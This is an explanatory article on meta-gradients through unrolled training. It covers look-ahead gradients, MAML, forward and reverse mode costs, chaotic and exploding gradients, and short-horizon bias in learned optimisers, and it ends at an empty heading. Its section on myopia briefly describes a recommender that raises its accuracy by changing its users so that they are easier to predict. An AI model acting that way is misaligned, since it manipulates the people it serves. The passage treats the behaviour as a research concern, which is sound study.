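# Meta-gradients and unrolled optimisation as training signals that look ahead

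## What a meta-gradient is, and in what sense it looks ahead

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that fix what output the network gives for each input. A loss function scores the outputs on a batch of data (lower is better), and the gradient is the list of derivatives of that loss, one for each weight. A gradient step moves every weight a short way against its own derivative. For weights $w$, loss $l$ and learning rate $a$, which sets the size of the step, the new weights are

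$$w_1 = w - a\,l'(w).$$

A training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times on fresh batches, and each step depends only on the slope at the current weights. Suppose two small changes to the weights lower today's loss by the same amount, but one of them also makes the next thousand steps progress faster. The ordinary gradient does not distinguish between them. In *In-Loop Meta-Learning with Gradient-Alignment Reward*, Müller, Biedenkapp and Hutter (2021) call the ordinary step greedy and propose the loss at the following step as a second score.

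A meta-gradient is the derivative of a result measured after one or more training steps with respect to something that was in place before them. This derivative exists because a training run is a long calculation made of differentiable pieces, so the chain rule applies to the whole run as it does to the layers of a network.

### Training as a repeated map

Write $s_t$ for the state of training after $t$ steps: the weights, plus anything the optimiser keeps between steps, such as running averages of past gradients. Write $z$ for the part of the setup that one would like to tune. Every step then has the form

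$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z),$$

and after $T$ steps the run ends in $s_T$. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, start from this form, which covers most large-scale training. In the simplest case $h_t$ is the gradient step above and $z$ is the learning rate.

The *inner loop* is the ordinary training process, which applies $h_t$ repeatedly to update the weights. An *outer loop* adjusts $z$ according to how the inner loop turned out, as measured by the *outer loss*, which is usually the model's loss on examples outside the training set. The entries of $z$, called *meta-parameters*, can be a learning rate, the weights of a learned optimiser, the importance of each training example, a loss function, or the model's own starting weights. A yes-or-no choice, such as whether to include a document in the training data, has no derivative, so Engstrom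 and colleagues replace it with a continuous importance weight. Some papers use "hyperparameter" and "hypergradient" instead of "meta-parameter" and "meta-gradient".

*Unrolling* means writing a run of training steps as one long nested expression, $h_{T-1}(\dots h_1(h_0(s_0, z), z)\dots, z)$, so that one can differentiate it. The *horizon* is the number of later training steps whose effects the outer signal takes into account; an ordinary gradient has a horizon of zero. Unrolling a long run takes a lot of compute, so a common approach is *truncation*, which cuts the run into short windows and ignores any effect that crosses a window's edge. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) explains that short windows allow many updates of the meta-parameters from a single run, each taking little compute, but their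 gradients can be biased.

### One step ahead, worked by hand

A horizon of one is enough to show what changes. Let the meta-parameter be the starting weight itself, a single number $w$, and let the outer loss be the ordinary loss after one gradient step. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,l\big(w - a\,l'(w)\big) = l'(w_1)\,\big(1 - a\,l''(w)\big).$$

This formula uses the slope at the new point $w_1$ instead of the old one, and multiplies it by a factor that contains the curvature $l''(w)$, the rate at which the slope changes.

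With $l(w) = w^4/4$, $w = 1$ and $a = 0.1$, the slope at the start is 1. The myopic gradient, which counts only the current loss, is therefore 1. The gradient step gives $w_1 = 0.9$, where the slope is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The curvature at the start is 3, so the factor is $1 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.7$. The look-ahead gradient is $0.729 \times 0.7$, or about 0.51.

The 0.7 is the fraction of a small change in the starting weight that remains after the step. If the starting weight rises to 1.01, the slope is steeper, so the step is longer, and the extra length cancels about 30 per cent of the increase. With this extra factor, the gradient accounts for the starting weight's effect on the coming update as well as its effect on the present loss.

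That credit can reverse the direction of the gradient. At $w = 2$ the myopic gradient is 8, so an ordinary step lowers $w$. The factor is $1 - 0.1 \times 12 = -0.2$ and the slope at $w_1 = 1.2$ is 1.728, so the look-ahead gradient is about $-0.35$, which favours raising $w$. Starting at 2.1 gives a higher initial loss than starting at 2 (4.86 against 4), but the update lands at 1.17 instead of 1.2, where the loss is lower. Even with a horizon of one update, the look-ahead signal favours a higher current loss when the next update more than makes up the difference.

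In a real network $w$ is a long vector, the curvature is the Hessian (the matrix $H$ of all second derivatives), and the factor becomes $I - aH$. The best-known use of this factor is in model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017 to find starting weights from which a network learns a new task in a few steps. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2019) gives MAML's one-step objective as the average over tasks of $f_i(w - \alpha \nabla f_i(w))$, where $f_i$ is the loss on task $i$. The weights that minimise the average loss before the step are close to the solutions of the most probable tasks, while those that minimise it after the step are shifted towards the solutions of tasks on which gradient descent makes slow progress. This is because gradient descent does well on an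 easy task from almost any starting weights.

*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) gives a toy case in which training on the average loss is useless but training for performance after adaptation works. Each task is to reproduce a sine wave of random height and phase from a few sampled points. The waves cancel when averaged over phases, so the network that minimises the average loss outputs zero everywhere. Starting weights trained for performance after adaptation also output roughly zero, so a myopic loss, measured before any adaptation, is about the same for both networks. But the second network has different internal features, which let it recover a particular wave after 32 gradient steps on ten points.

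The same paper works out what the look-ahead term rewards when successive steps use different batches. Call the gradients of two batches at the starting weights $g_1$ and $g_2$. For small learning rates, the expected MAML gradient is approximately the gradient of

$$L - a\,(g_1 \cdot g_2),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss. Descending it lowers the loss and raises the inner product of the two gradients. A positive inner product means that a step on one batch also lowers the loss on the other, so the extra credit goes to weights at which learning from one batch helps with the next. The approximation needs the learning rate times the number of steps to be small, and one should not lean on it for long runs.

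Many implementations drop the factor $I - aH$ because second derivatives take a lot of compute. In the worked example, this first-order shortcut gives 0.729 instead of 0.51 at $w = 1$, which is harmless, but $+1.73$ instead of $-0.35$ at $w = 2$, which has the wrong sign. The shortcut still looks ahead to some extent because it takes the slope at $w_1$; in the expansion by Nichol and colleagues, it keeps half of the alignment term. Fallah and colleagues prove that it cannot in general reach arbitrary accuracy, because its error has a floor that grows with the inner learning rate and with the differences between tasks. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) also treats this bias as irreducible. Finn and colleagues nonetheless found the shortcut nearly as good as full MAML on Mini-ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark with few examples per class.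 These results are consistent because the floor is low when the inner steps are small or the tasks resemble each other.

### Longer horizons, and what the derivative costs

For a run of $T$ steps, let $A_t$ be the derivative of the state $s_t$ with respect to the state before it, and $B_t$ the direct effect of the meta-parameters on step $t$. With outer loss $E$, the meta-gradient is

$$\frac{dE}{dz} = E'(s_T)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(A_T A_{T-1}\cdots A_{t+1}\big)\,B_t.$$

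Each term in the sum traces the effect of $z$ at one step. $B_t$ is the direct effect of $z$ on step $t$, and the chain of $A$'s carries that effect through every later step to the end. Truncation shortens the chains, so they carry the effect through fewer steps.

The starting weights enter only once, before the first step, so for them the sum reduces to the single product $A_T \cdots A_1$. The 0.7 above was such a product with one factor. A second step in the same example adds a factor of 0.757, and the look-ahead gradient falls to about 0.30 as the outcome of the run comes to depend less on the starting weights. Where the factors are larger than one in size, the product grows exponentially, which is the main obstacle to long horizons.

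A learning rate acts at every step. After one step, its meta-gradient is $-l'(w_1)\,l'(w)$, the negative of the product of the loss's slopes before and after the step. In the example this is $-0.729$, so raising the learning rate from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the loss after the step by about 0.007.

*Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) describes the two standard orders for multiplying out the sum.

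*Reverse mode* runs training to the end and then works backwards. It starts from $E'(s_T)$, multiplies by $A_T$, then by $A_{T-1}$, and so on, adding the contribution of $B_t$ at each stage. This is backpropagation with training steps in place of layers. One backward sweep gives the derivative for every meta-parameter, however many there are, and takes a small multiple of the time of the training run. But the sweep needs the states in reverse order, and the plain method stores them all. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (2015) identifies this storage as the reason the method fails on problems of realistic size. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that fully automatic differentiation, which records every elementary operation, would need terabytes even for a toy model trained on MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits.

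*Forward mode* carries the derivative along during training. It keeps a matrix $Z_t$, the sensitivity of the current state to each meta-parameter, and updates it by

$$Z_t = A_t Z_{t-1} + B_t.$$

Nothing from earlier steps has to be stored, and a meta-gradient is available at every step, so the outer loop can adjust a learning rate during training. But $Z_t$ has one column per meta-parameter, so computing time is multiplied by the number of meta-parameters. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (2020) notes that memory scales with the number of meta-parameters times the number of weights.

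Forward mode suits a few meta-parameters, and reverse mode suits many. For a network of a million weights and a run of 10,000 steps, plain reverse mode stores ten billion numbers, about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Forward mode for two meta-parameters, such as a learning rate and a momentum coefficient, adds only two million numbers. With 5,000 meta-parameters, it needs five billion numbers and roughly 5,000 times the computation, while the requirements of reverse mode hardly change. If the meta-parameters are the starting weights, forward mode would need a million columns, so only reverse mode is practical. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes how checkpointing reduces reverse mode's memory use by storing on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ states and recomputing the others when the backward sweep reaches them.

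Even a one-step meta-gradient, which has the shortest horizon, slows training and uses more memory. On a mid-sized image classifier, Müller and colleagues found that it made each training step take about 6.4 times as long and use 2.7 to 3.1 times the memory.

Implicit differentiation differentiates the condition that holds once training has converged, rather than the training steps that led there, so it doesn't need a stored trajectory. For the same reason, it gives no direct gradient for a learning rate or for starting weights, which affect the result through those steps.

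### Adjusting the setup and adjusting the model

A learning rate or a data weight is not part of the model. Franceschi and colleagues took 5,000 MNIST training images, corrupted the labels of half of them, and gave every image its own weight in the training loss. An outer loop then adjusted the 5,000 weights to lower the error on clean validation images, and it picked out corrupted examples. Adjusting the weights to lower the training loss could not have done this because, as Müller and colleagues point out, choosing data to minimise that loss favours easy data.

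In this kind of setup, the model still learns by ordinary gradient steps. The look-ahead signal affects the model's weights only by changing how the model is trained. Similarly, with a learned optimiser, which is often a neural network too, the meta-gradient trains the optimiser's weights, not those of the model being optimised.

Starting weights are part of the model, so an outer loop that optimises them changes the network itself because of what later updates will turn it into. Any property of the network that alters the course of later training can receive direct credit. In MAML that property is readiness to adapt, but the mathematics allows for others.

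The paths the derivative follows also determine which effects receive credit. Müller and colleagues test the current update on the next training batch, but their meta-parameters can also influence that batch, for instance by controlling how its images are distorted. The full meta-gradient therefore has one term that rewards a more useful update and another that rewards making the test easier. They remove the second term by treating the later meta-parameters as constants when differentiating.

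### Three senses of "myopic"

In this literature, "myopic" can describe a training signal, an objective or a model. A *training signal* is myopic if it does not account for later updates, as is the case for the ordinary gradient. An *objective* is myopic if it leaves out later rewards. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts and collects rewards, a discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks each reward for every step of delay, and $\gamma = 0$ leaves only the immediate reward. A *model* is myopic if it selects its outputs without regard to later outcomes.

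When a chess program is trained with ordinary gradient steps and a discount factor near one, its objective is far-sighted but its training signal is myopic. Training credits a queen sacrifice for a win thirty moves later, but it does not credit a weight update for improving the next update.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports an experiment with the reverse combination. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, where defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. With $\gamma = 0$ the objective favours defection every time, and agents trained in the ordinary way did defect. When the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced low-scoring agents with copies of high-scoring ones, the agents often cooperated. Some agents trained by Q-learning, a method that estimates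 the value of each action, also cooperated with $\gamma = 0$ and no outer loop, so a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition in the model, and holds that the first is not sufficient for the second. Its test case is a button that gives $+1$ reward in this episode and $-10$ in the next. A training signal confined to one episode favours pressing the button, while a model that weighs the next episode would refrain. But if the button never comes up in training, two models that differ only in how they would treat it earn the same reward, so the signal cannot select between them. The sine-wave network is the opposite case, because an outer loop chose its starting weights for their effect many steps later, yet the network only maps one number to another and has no representation of the future.

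Alignment researchers care about these distinctions because a model's outputs can affect its own later training. A news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's later data caused by its own outputs. They call an incentive for such behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise performance, *revealed* if the learning algorithm would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. Under a myopic signal, the incentive can be present without being revealed, because the benefit arrives only at later steps and the current gradient doesn't include it. A look-ahead signal might reveal the incentive if it includes the effect of the model's outputs on its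 later data.

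## Why gradients through long training runs explode

Over a long run, the product of per-step factors in the meta-gradient tends to become very small or very large. Learning a learning rate is the simplest case. Take plain gradient descent for $T$ steps at a fixed rate, written $\theta$ here because it is the meta-parameter, and let the outer loss be the loss $\ell$ at the end of the run. Metz and colleagues give the meta-gradient as

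$$\frac{d\ell(w_T)}{d\theta} = \Big\langle g_T,\; -\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1}(I-\theta H_j)\Big)\,g_i\Big\rangle,$$

where $g_i$ and $H_i$ are the gradient and the Hessian after $i$ steps, and the angle brackets stand for an inner product.

This is the earlier general sum over training steps, applied to a learning rate. A slight increase in $\theta$ lengthens the step from $w_i$, which displaces the weights along $-g_i$. Each later step multiplies this displacement by $I-\theta H_j$. The inner product of the total displacement with $g_T$ gives the change in the final loss.

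Along a direction with curvature $h$, a gradient step with learning rate $\theta$ multiplies the small gap between two neighbouring runs by $1-\theta h$. The size of this factor is below one when $0 < h < 2/\theta$. It is above one when $h > 2/\theta$, because the valley is so steep that each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away than it started. It is also above one on a ridge, where $h$ is negative. With a lower learning rate, runs on opposite sides of the ridge move apart more slowly, but they still move apart.

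### A quadratic example

Let $\ell(w) = w^2/2$ and start at $w_0 = 1$. The slope at $w$ is $w$ and the curvature is 1 everywhere, so each step multiplies the weight by $1-\theta$. The final loss is $(1-\theta)^{2T}/2$, and its derivative with respect to the learning rate is

$$-T(1-\theta)^{2T-1}.$$

For a run of 50 steps this gives:

| Learning rate | Factor per step | Final loss | Meta-gradient |
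|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.18 | −18.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻³¹ | −8 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 6,900 | +6 × 10⁵ |

The gradient vanishes at a learning rate of 0.5 and explodes at 2.1, though both values are exact. At 0.5 the run reached the minimum long before step 50, so changing the rate would gain almost nothing. At 2.1 the weight grows by 10 per cent a step, and the gradient's positive sign correctly indicates that the rate should be lower. But an outer loop that updates $\theta$ in proportion to the gradient would barely change it in the first case and, even with an outer learning rate of 0.001, would move it by about 600 in the second.

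With more than one weight, the meta-gradient contribution from one direction can vanish while another explodes in the same run. If we add a second direction with curvature 4.2 and keep the learning rate at 0.5, the factor along the new direction is $1 - 0.5 \times 4.2 = -1.1$. Its contribution to the meta-gradient is about $10^7$, compared with $-8 \times 10^{-29}$ from the old direction, so the total reflects only the steepest direction.

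This kind of explosion is a mild problem. The gradient still has the right sign, so an outer loop could cap its size and move in the right direction. Neural networks can produce a worse problem.

### Jacobians, Lyapunov exponents and chaos

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) treats training as one of many systems that repeat a differentiable step, along with recurrent networks and physics simulators. The Jacobian of a step is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one; for gradient descent it is $I - \theta H$. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks displacements along particular directions. If the largest eigenvalue typically has a magnitude above one, displacements can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the derivative through the whole run grows with them.

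The eigenvalues of single steps are only a guide to growth over a long run, because the direction of greatest stretching can change from one step to the next. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes a small transformer that trained with several Hessian eigenvalues 5 to 14 per cent above $2/\theta$. In the quadratic example, eigenvalues that large would give factors of −1.1 to −1.28 per step, and the run would diverge. In the transformer, the leading eigenvalues changed order at every step, and the curvature along the step that training took stayed at $2/\theta$. This is a single-author preprint with experiments on a laptop, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the caution against reading too much into one step's spectrum is mathematically sound.

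A Lyapunov exponent measures the whole product instead. For a tiny displacement $q$ and $K$ steps with Jacobians $J_1, \dots, J_K$, it is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{\lVert J_K\cdots J_1\,q\rVert}{\lVert q\rVert},$$

the average logarithmic growth per step. In the quadratic example it is $-0.69$ at a learning rate of 0.5 and $+0.095$ at 2.1. Its inverse, when positive, is the Lyapunov time, the number of steps in which a displacement grows about 2.7-fold. List, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics*, cite earlier work in which the stability of gradients through recurrent networks tracked the Lyapunov time of the physical system that the networks predicted.

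A system is chaotic when neighbouring states separate exponentially while every state stays within a bounded region. Since the states can't separate for ever, the dynamics must keep folding the stretched region back onto itself. A positive exponent alone therefore doesn't make a system chaotic. The quadratic at 2.1 has one, but its weights grow without bound and neighbouring runs keep their order.

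Gradient descent can become chaotic with a single weight. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, use the double-well loss $V(w) = w^4/4 - w^2/2$, which has minima at $-1$ and $1$. At low learning rates, the weight settles into one of them. As the learning rate rises, the weight cycles through two values, then four, then eight, and eventually wanders without repeating.

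### Why an exact derivative can be useless

At a learning rate of exactly 2, one can solve the double-well example by hand. The update becomes $w \to 3w - 2w^3$. Write the starting weight as $\sqrt{2}\cos\varphi$. By the triple-angle formula, each step triples the angle $\varphi$ and flips the sign of the weight, so the loss after $T$ steps is

$$-\tfrac{1}{4}\sin^2\!\big(2\cdot 3^{T}\varphi\big).$$

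This loss always stays between $-0.25$ and 0. After 50 steps, though, $3^T$ is about $7 \times 10^{23}$, and the slope with respect to $\varphi$ reaches $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ in size and changes sign each time $\varphi$ moves by about $10^{-24}$. Ordinary double-precision numbers near 1 are about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ apart, so a computer cannot represent a change in $\varphi$ small enough for the slope to be useful. Over any range of angles that an outer loop could act on, the average loss is flat at $-1/8$, so the starting weight makes no practical difference.

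Capping the gradient does not help here, because its sign is as arbitrary as its size. In any chaotic run, a change $\delta$ in the setup grows to roughly $\delta e^{\lambda T}$ after $T$ steps. The derivative stops being a good guide once that displacement is as large as the bumps in the loss, so the neighbourhood in which it holds shrinks like $e^{-\lambda T}$. With $\lambda = 0.68$, which Jiménez-González and colleagues measured on a small network, its size is on the order of $10^{-9}$ after 30 steps and $10^{-15}$ after 50.

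The double well at this learning rate has no underlying trend, but other chaotic outer losses may well have one. The 2021 paper by Metz and colleagues illustrates this with a wide bowl, $(x/10)^2$, plus a sine ripple of height 0.1. Making the ripple finer raises its slope without limit while its height stays the same. At $x = 5$ the bowl has a slope of 0.1, while a ripple with 16 waves per unit of $x$ has slopes of up to 10 in either direction. The derivative at a point then comes almost entirely from the ripple, but comparing loss values a few units apart still shows which way is down. Smoothing the outer loss makes use of this wider trend, as does estimating its gradient with evolution strategies, from the losses of randomly perturbed copies.

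### Demonstrations from 2019 to 2021

In their 2019 paper, Metz and colleagues trained a single weight on the loss $(w-4)(w-3)w^2$, which has a shallow minimum at 0 and a deeper one near 3.5. The weight started at $-1.2$, and the meta-parameter was the momentum, which sets how much of its previous movement the optimiser carries into the next step. With low momentum, the weight stopped at 0. With slightly more, it crossed the hump between the minima and settled in the deeper one, and with more still, it swung between the two before settling in one. The final loss was a smooth function of the momentum for short runs, but for long runs it was nearly flat in places, with near-vertical cliffs where the outcome switched from one minimum to the other. At a cliff, the weight almost stalls on top of the hump, where the curvature is negative and runs with slightly different momentum move apart. Varying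 the learning rate instead produced the same pattern, with or without momentum.

On the flat stretches the derivative is accurate and small, but it gives no information about the better minimum beyond the next cliff. At the cliff it is enormous. An outer loop therefore has trouble using the derivative even in this mild case, which has only a handful of cliffs and no continuous chaos.

In the same paper, the researchers then trained a small two-layer neural network for 40 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each weight's step by running averages of past gradients. They repeated the run at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a spread of about 1 per cent, and held every source of randomness fixed. The runs stayed close at first but ended as drastically different trained networks. These learning rates are extreme. In another experiment in the paper, 0.001 was close to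 the best rate for training a small two-layer network with Adam. The experiment shows that chaos can set in within 40 steps, but it doesn't establish how common chaos is at the rates people use.

One of the three systems that Metz and colleagues studied in 2021 was a learned optimiser, a small neural network that outputs the weight updates for another network, here a two-layer classifier of MNIST digits. With a fixed batch of data and no randomness, the outer loss along a line through the optimiser's weights was smooth for short runs. For longer runs, it was smooth in some stretches and curved sharply in others. They also measured how much the meta-gradient varied when they perturbed the optimiser's weights slightly. The variance grew modestly with run length at some settings and exponentially at others.

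The paper reports that many randomly chosen directions gave flat, well-behaved losses, and that the starting point and direction in its plot were chosen from ten candidates because they showed the instability. The experiment shows that chaotic regions exist but doesn't estimate how much of the space they fill. The paper also reports that very small learning rates usually restore stability, and that optimisation tends to move towards unstable regions anyway.

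The second system was the Ant, a simulated walking robot controlled by a neural network. Its repeated steps are steps of physics, so it is evidence about the mathematics of unrolling more than about training runs, but it gives the cleanest check of the Jacobian account. From an ordinary random start, many eigenvalues of the one-step Jacobian had magnitudes above one, and both the largest eigenvalue of the accumulated product and the gradient grew exponentially. Multiplying the controller's starting weights by 0.01 made the eigenvalues cluster near one and kept the gradient under control. Training with the full gradient through 400 steps failed at every setting tried. Capping the gradient also failed, as one would expect if its direction is wrong and not just its size. The robot learned to walk only when the run was cut into shorter windows, and only for a narrow range of window lengths.

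The third system packed disks of two sizes into a box. An optimiser moved the disks towards a low-energy arrangement, and the researchers differentiated the final energy with respect to the diameter of the smaller disks. From random starting positions, tiny changes led to different packings, and the variance of the gradient grew quickly with the number of steps. Earlier work had successfully tuned the diameter using the same equations and the same kind of derivative. The only difference was that it started from positions near a stable packing.

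By then some of the same researchers had stopped using the derivative of the outer loss to train learned optimisers. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues called that loss "extremely non-smooth" and switched to evolution strategies.

### How sensitive training is: measurements since 2025

These demonstrations used toy problems, tiny networks or hand-picked directions. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured sensitivity more directly, in ordinary training. They trained an image classifier (ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 dataset) up to some point, copied it, changed one copy slightly, and trained both to the end on identical batches. They then measured the loss barrier, the amount by which the loss rises along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A high barrier means the runs ended in different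 valleys of the loss surface.

At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a high barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect 0.5 per cent of the way through the run, and after the halfway point only very large ones, about 10 per cent of the scale of the initial weights, left any barrier. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar turning point with perturbations of $10^{-7}$, at about step 2,500 for one CIFAR-10 network and between steps 100 and 500 for another.

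If sensitivity always faded like this, meta-parameters that act late in training, such as the weight of an example near the end of the data, would have well-behaved derivatives. This is because, in the formula at the start of this section, the effect of step $i$ passes only through the factors that come after it. An outer loop could also start from a checkpoint past the sensitive phase. The starting weights would remain the hard case, since their effect passes through every factor.

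Language models complicate this. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports similar paired experiments on a model with 77 million parameters over 5,000 steps. The most sensitive checkpoints came mid-run, between steps 1,500 and 3,500 depending on the random seed, and the least sensitive came after step 4,000. In one run, perturbing the weights by $10^{-5}$ at step 2,000 made the updates of the two copies differ by 96 per cent of their size 200 steps later. The same perturbation at step 4,000 led to a difference of 4 per cent. Perturbing Adam's running averages instead of the weights had about the same effect, so an analysis that tracks only the weights misses part of the state.

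The two results need not conflict. Kwok and colleagues trained their main classifier with plain stochastic gradient descent and found that Adam made training less stable. Barriers are also a coarser measure than differences between updates. They found exceptions in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. Pre-trained networks were generally orders of magnitude more stable than newly initialised ones, but longer pre-training made some language models more sensitive during fine-tuning. Sensitivity tends to be lower late in a run, but not always.

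In both papers, the size of the perturbation had little effect on how far the runs separated, which may matter more for meta-gradients than the papers' more prominent findings. Where a derivative is accurate, a perturbation ten times smaller should produce a displacement about ten times smaller. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the two runs followed nearly the same curve for all the perturbation sizes they tried. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, increasing the perturbation of the weights a hundredfold, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, changed the average separation after 200 steps only a little. At the sensitive points, the derivative is therefore probably accurate only for perturbations smaller than any of these.

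Kwok and colleagues also report that the distance between runs did not grow exponentially over training, although the simple Jacobian picture predicts that it should. Jiménez-González and colleagues did see exponential growth on a small MNIST classifier, but under different conditions. They used the whole dataset in every step, a very high constant learning rate of 10, and perturbations of $10^{-8}$. The distance nearly doubled at each step for about 30 steps, with an average exponent of 0.68, and then levelled off. One possible explanation for the different results is that such a short burst may be hard to see in curves that span a whole run, but nobody seems to have tested this.

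Weights can diverge without changing the outer loss much. When Liu and colleagues continued the perturbed runs from the sensitive checkpoint for 1,000 steps, the two copies disagreed on the most likely next token in about 27 per cent of cases, yet their average losses differed by at most 0.06 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of this loss). Better predictions on some tokens offset worse ones on others. For an outer loop that measures average loss, the broad trend may therefore be usable, but small ripples around it can still make up most of the derivative if they are closely spaced. An outer loss that depended on particular answers would be rougher. When the researchers perturbed a model with 1.5 billion parameters while continuing its pre-training, the copies disagreed in only about 2 per cent of cases.

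Larger models may also end up closer together after they diverge. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the output distributions of models trained from different seeds, a far bigger change than a small adjustment to one weight. The distributions converged early on, diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. Small differences seem to matter more in reinforcement learning after pre-training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that differences in floating-point rounding, such as those caused by using another model of graphics processor, can grow into large differences in behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it samples itself, so a rounding difference that changes one sampled token changes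 everything after it.

A run's sensitivity depends partly on choices engineers control. Kwok and colleagues found that a longer warm-up (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero), larger batches and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable, though combining the wide network with the longer warm-up did not remove the sensitivity at the very start. Engstrom and colleagues redesign the training routine to be smoother before they differentiate through it. More stable training may be slower. In the MNIST experiments of Jiménez-González and colleagues, runs at low learning rates showed no exponential divergence, but the network reached 90 per cent test accuracy in the fewest steps at a rate of about 7.5, where nearly every starting point had become chaotic.

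## Learned optimisers: biased short windows and noisy long ones

In 2019, Metz and colleagues built a learned optimiser, a small network that replaces a fixed update formula such as Adam's. It had a single hidden layer of 32 units and about a thousand weights. For each weight of the model being trained, it took in the gradient, the weight's current value, running averages of past gradients over several time scales, and the step number. It output a direction and the logarithm of a learning rate, and the update was the direction multiplied by that rate. Because the same network handled each weight separately, it could train models of any size.

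The outer loop adjusts the optimiser's weights to lower an outer loss, usually the inner network's average loss over the run or its final loss. A practical optimiser must work over many thousands of steps, so its training signal should account for effects that appear thousands of steps later. Short windows leave those effects out, and backpropagation through long ones makes the gradient explode.

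### Why short windows favour small steps

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied truncation on a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The loss is a bowl with curvature $h_i$ in direction $i$. At each step the optimiser gets the correct curvature but a randomly shifted minimum, which imitates the noise from training on small batches. The expected loss is

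$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\,(w_i^2+\sigma_i^2),$$

where $w_i$ is the distance from the true minimum and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the shift.

Two directions are enough to show the bias. Let the steep one have curvature 1 and noise variance 1, and the shallow one curvature 0.01 and no noise. Start with a mean squared distance of 1 in the steep direction and a distance of 10 in the shallow one, so that each contributes 0.5 to the loss, not counting the fixed noise term. Plain gradient descent then gives these expected losses:

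| Learning rate | Steps | Steep direction | Shallow direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.500 | 0.334 | 0.834 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.033 | 0.480 | 0.514 |
| 0.1 | 520 | 0.026 | 0.177 | 0.203 |
| 1 for 500 steps, then 0.1 for 20 | 520 | 0.033 | 0.00002 | 0.033 |

At a learning rate of 1, each step jumps to the shifted minimum in the steep direction, so the loss in that direction never falls. Cutting the rate to 0.1 averages out the noise and lowers the loss within a few steps, so an outer loop with a 20-step window selects 0.1. But at that rate the optimiser makes little progress in the shallow direction. Over 520 steps, the schedule whose loss stays high for the first 500 ends with about a sixth of the loss of the one that cuts the rate early.

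The bias occurs only when there is both noise and unequal curvature. Without noise, a learning rate of 1 would reach the minimum of the steep direction in one step, so lowering it would gain nothing. If all directions had the same curvature and noise, there would be no slow direction in which a lower rate delayed progress. Wu and colleagues prove that in this case, for gradient descent without momentum, the schedule that minimises the next step's loss is also the best over any horizon. Training a neural network usually involves both noise and very unequal curvature.

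In a version with 1,000 directions and 250 steps, the schedule optimised for the final loss reached a loss of 4.25. The best fixed learning rate and momentum reached 42.19, and the schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead reached 63.86. The schedule optimised for the final loss kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, while the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then lowered the rate.

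Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They fitted a decaying learning-rate schedule to a small MNIST classifier over horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. The schedule fitted to 100 steps decayed much faster than the one fitted to 20,000, and after 20,000 steps it had more than a thousand times the training loss. In a second experiment the outer loop adjusted the learning rate during training, looking five steps ahead. It soon cut the rate so far that progress nearly stopped. Using the same batch for all five steps removed the noise from the look-ahead, but the learning rate then rose until training became unstable.

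These experiments used exact meta-gradients and gave the outer loop ample time, so the problem was the short-horizon objective. A better outer optimiser would only have optimised that same objective more thoroughly.

Covering a long run with many short windows and adding up their gradients does not necessarily remove the bias. Metz and colleagues tested this in 2019 by tuning Adam's learning rate for a small MNIST network over runs of 10,000 steps. They started at 0.001, close to the best value. Short windows drove the rate down and made the outer loss worse, while windows of 1,000 or 10,000 steps raised the rate slightly and improved the loss. Gradients from early windows pushed the rate up strongly, and those from later windows pushed it down weakly. With short windows, the sum of these gradients was anti-correlated with the true gradient, so following it moved the learning rate the wrong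 way.

### Smoothing the outer loss

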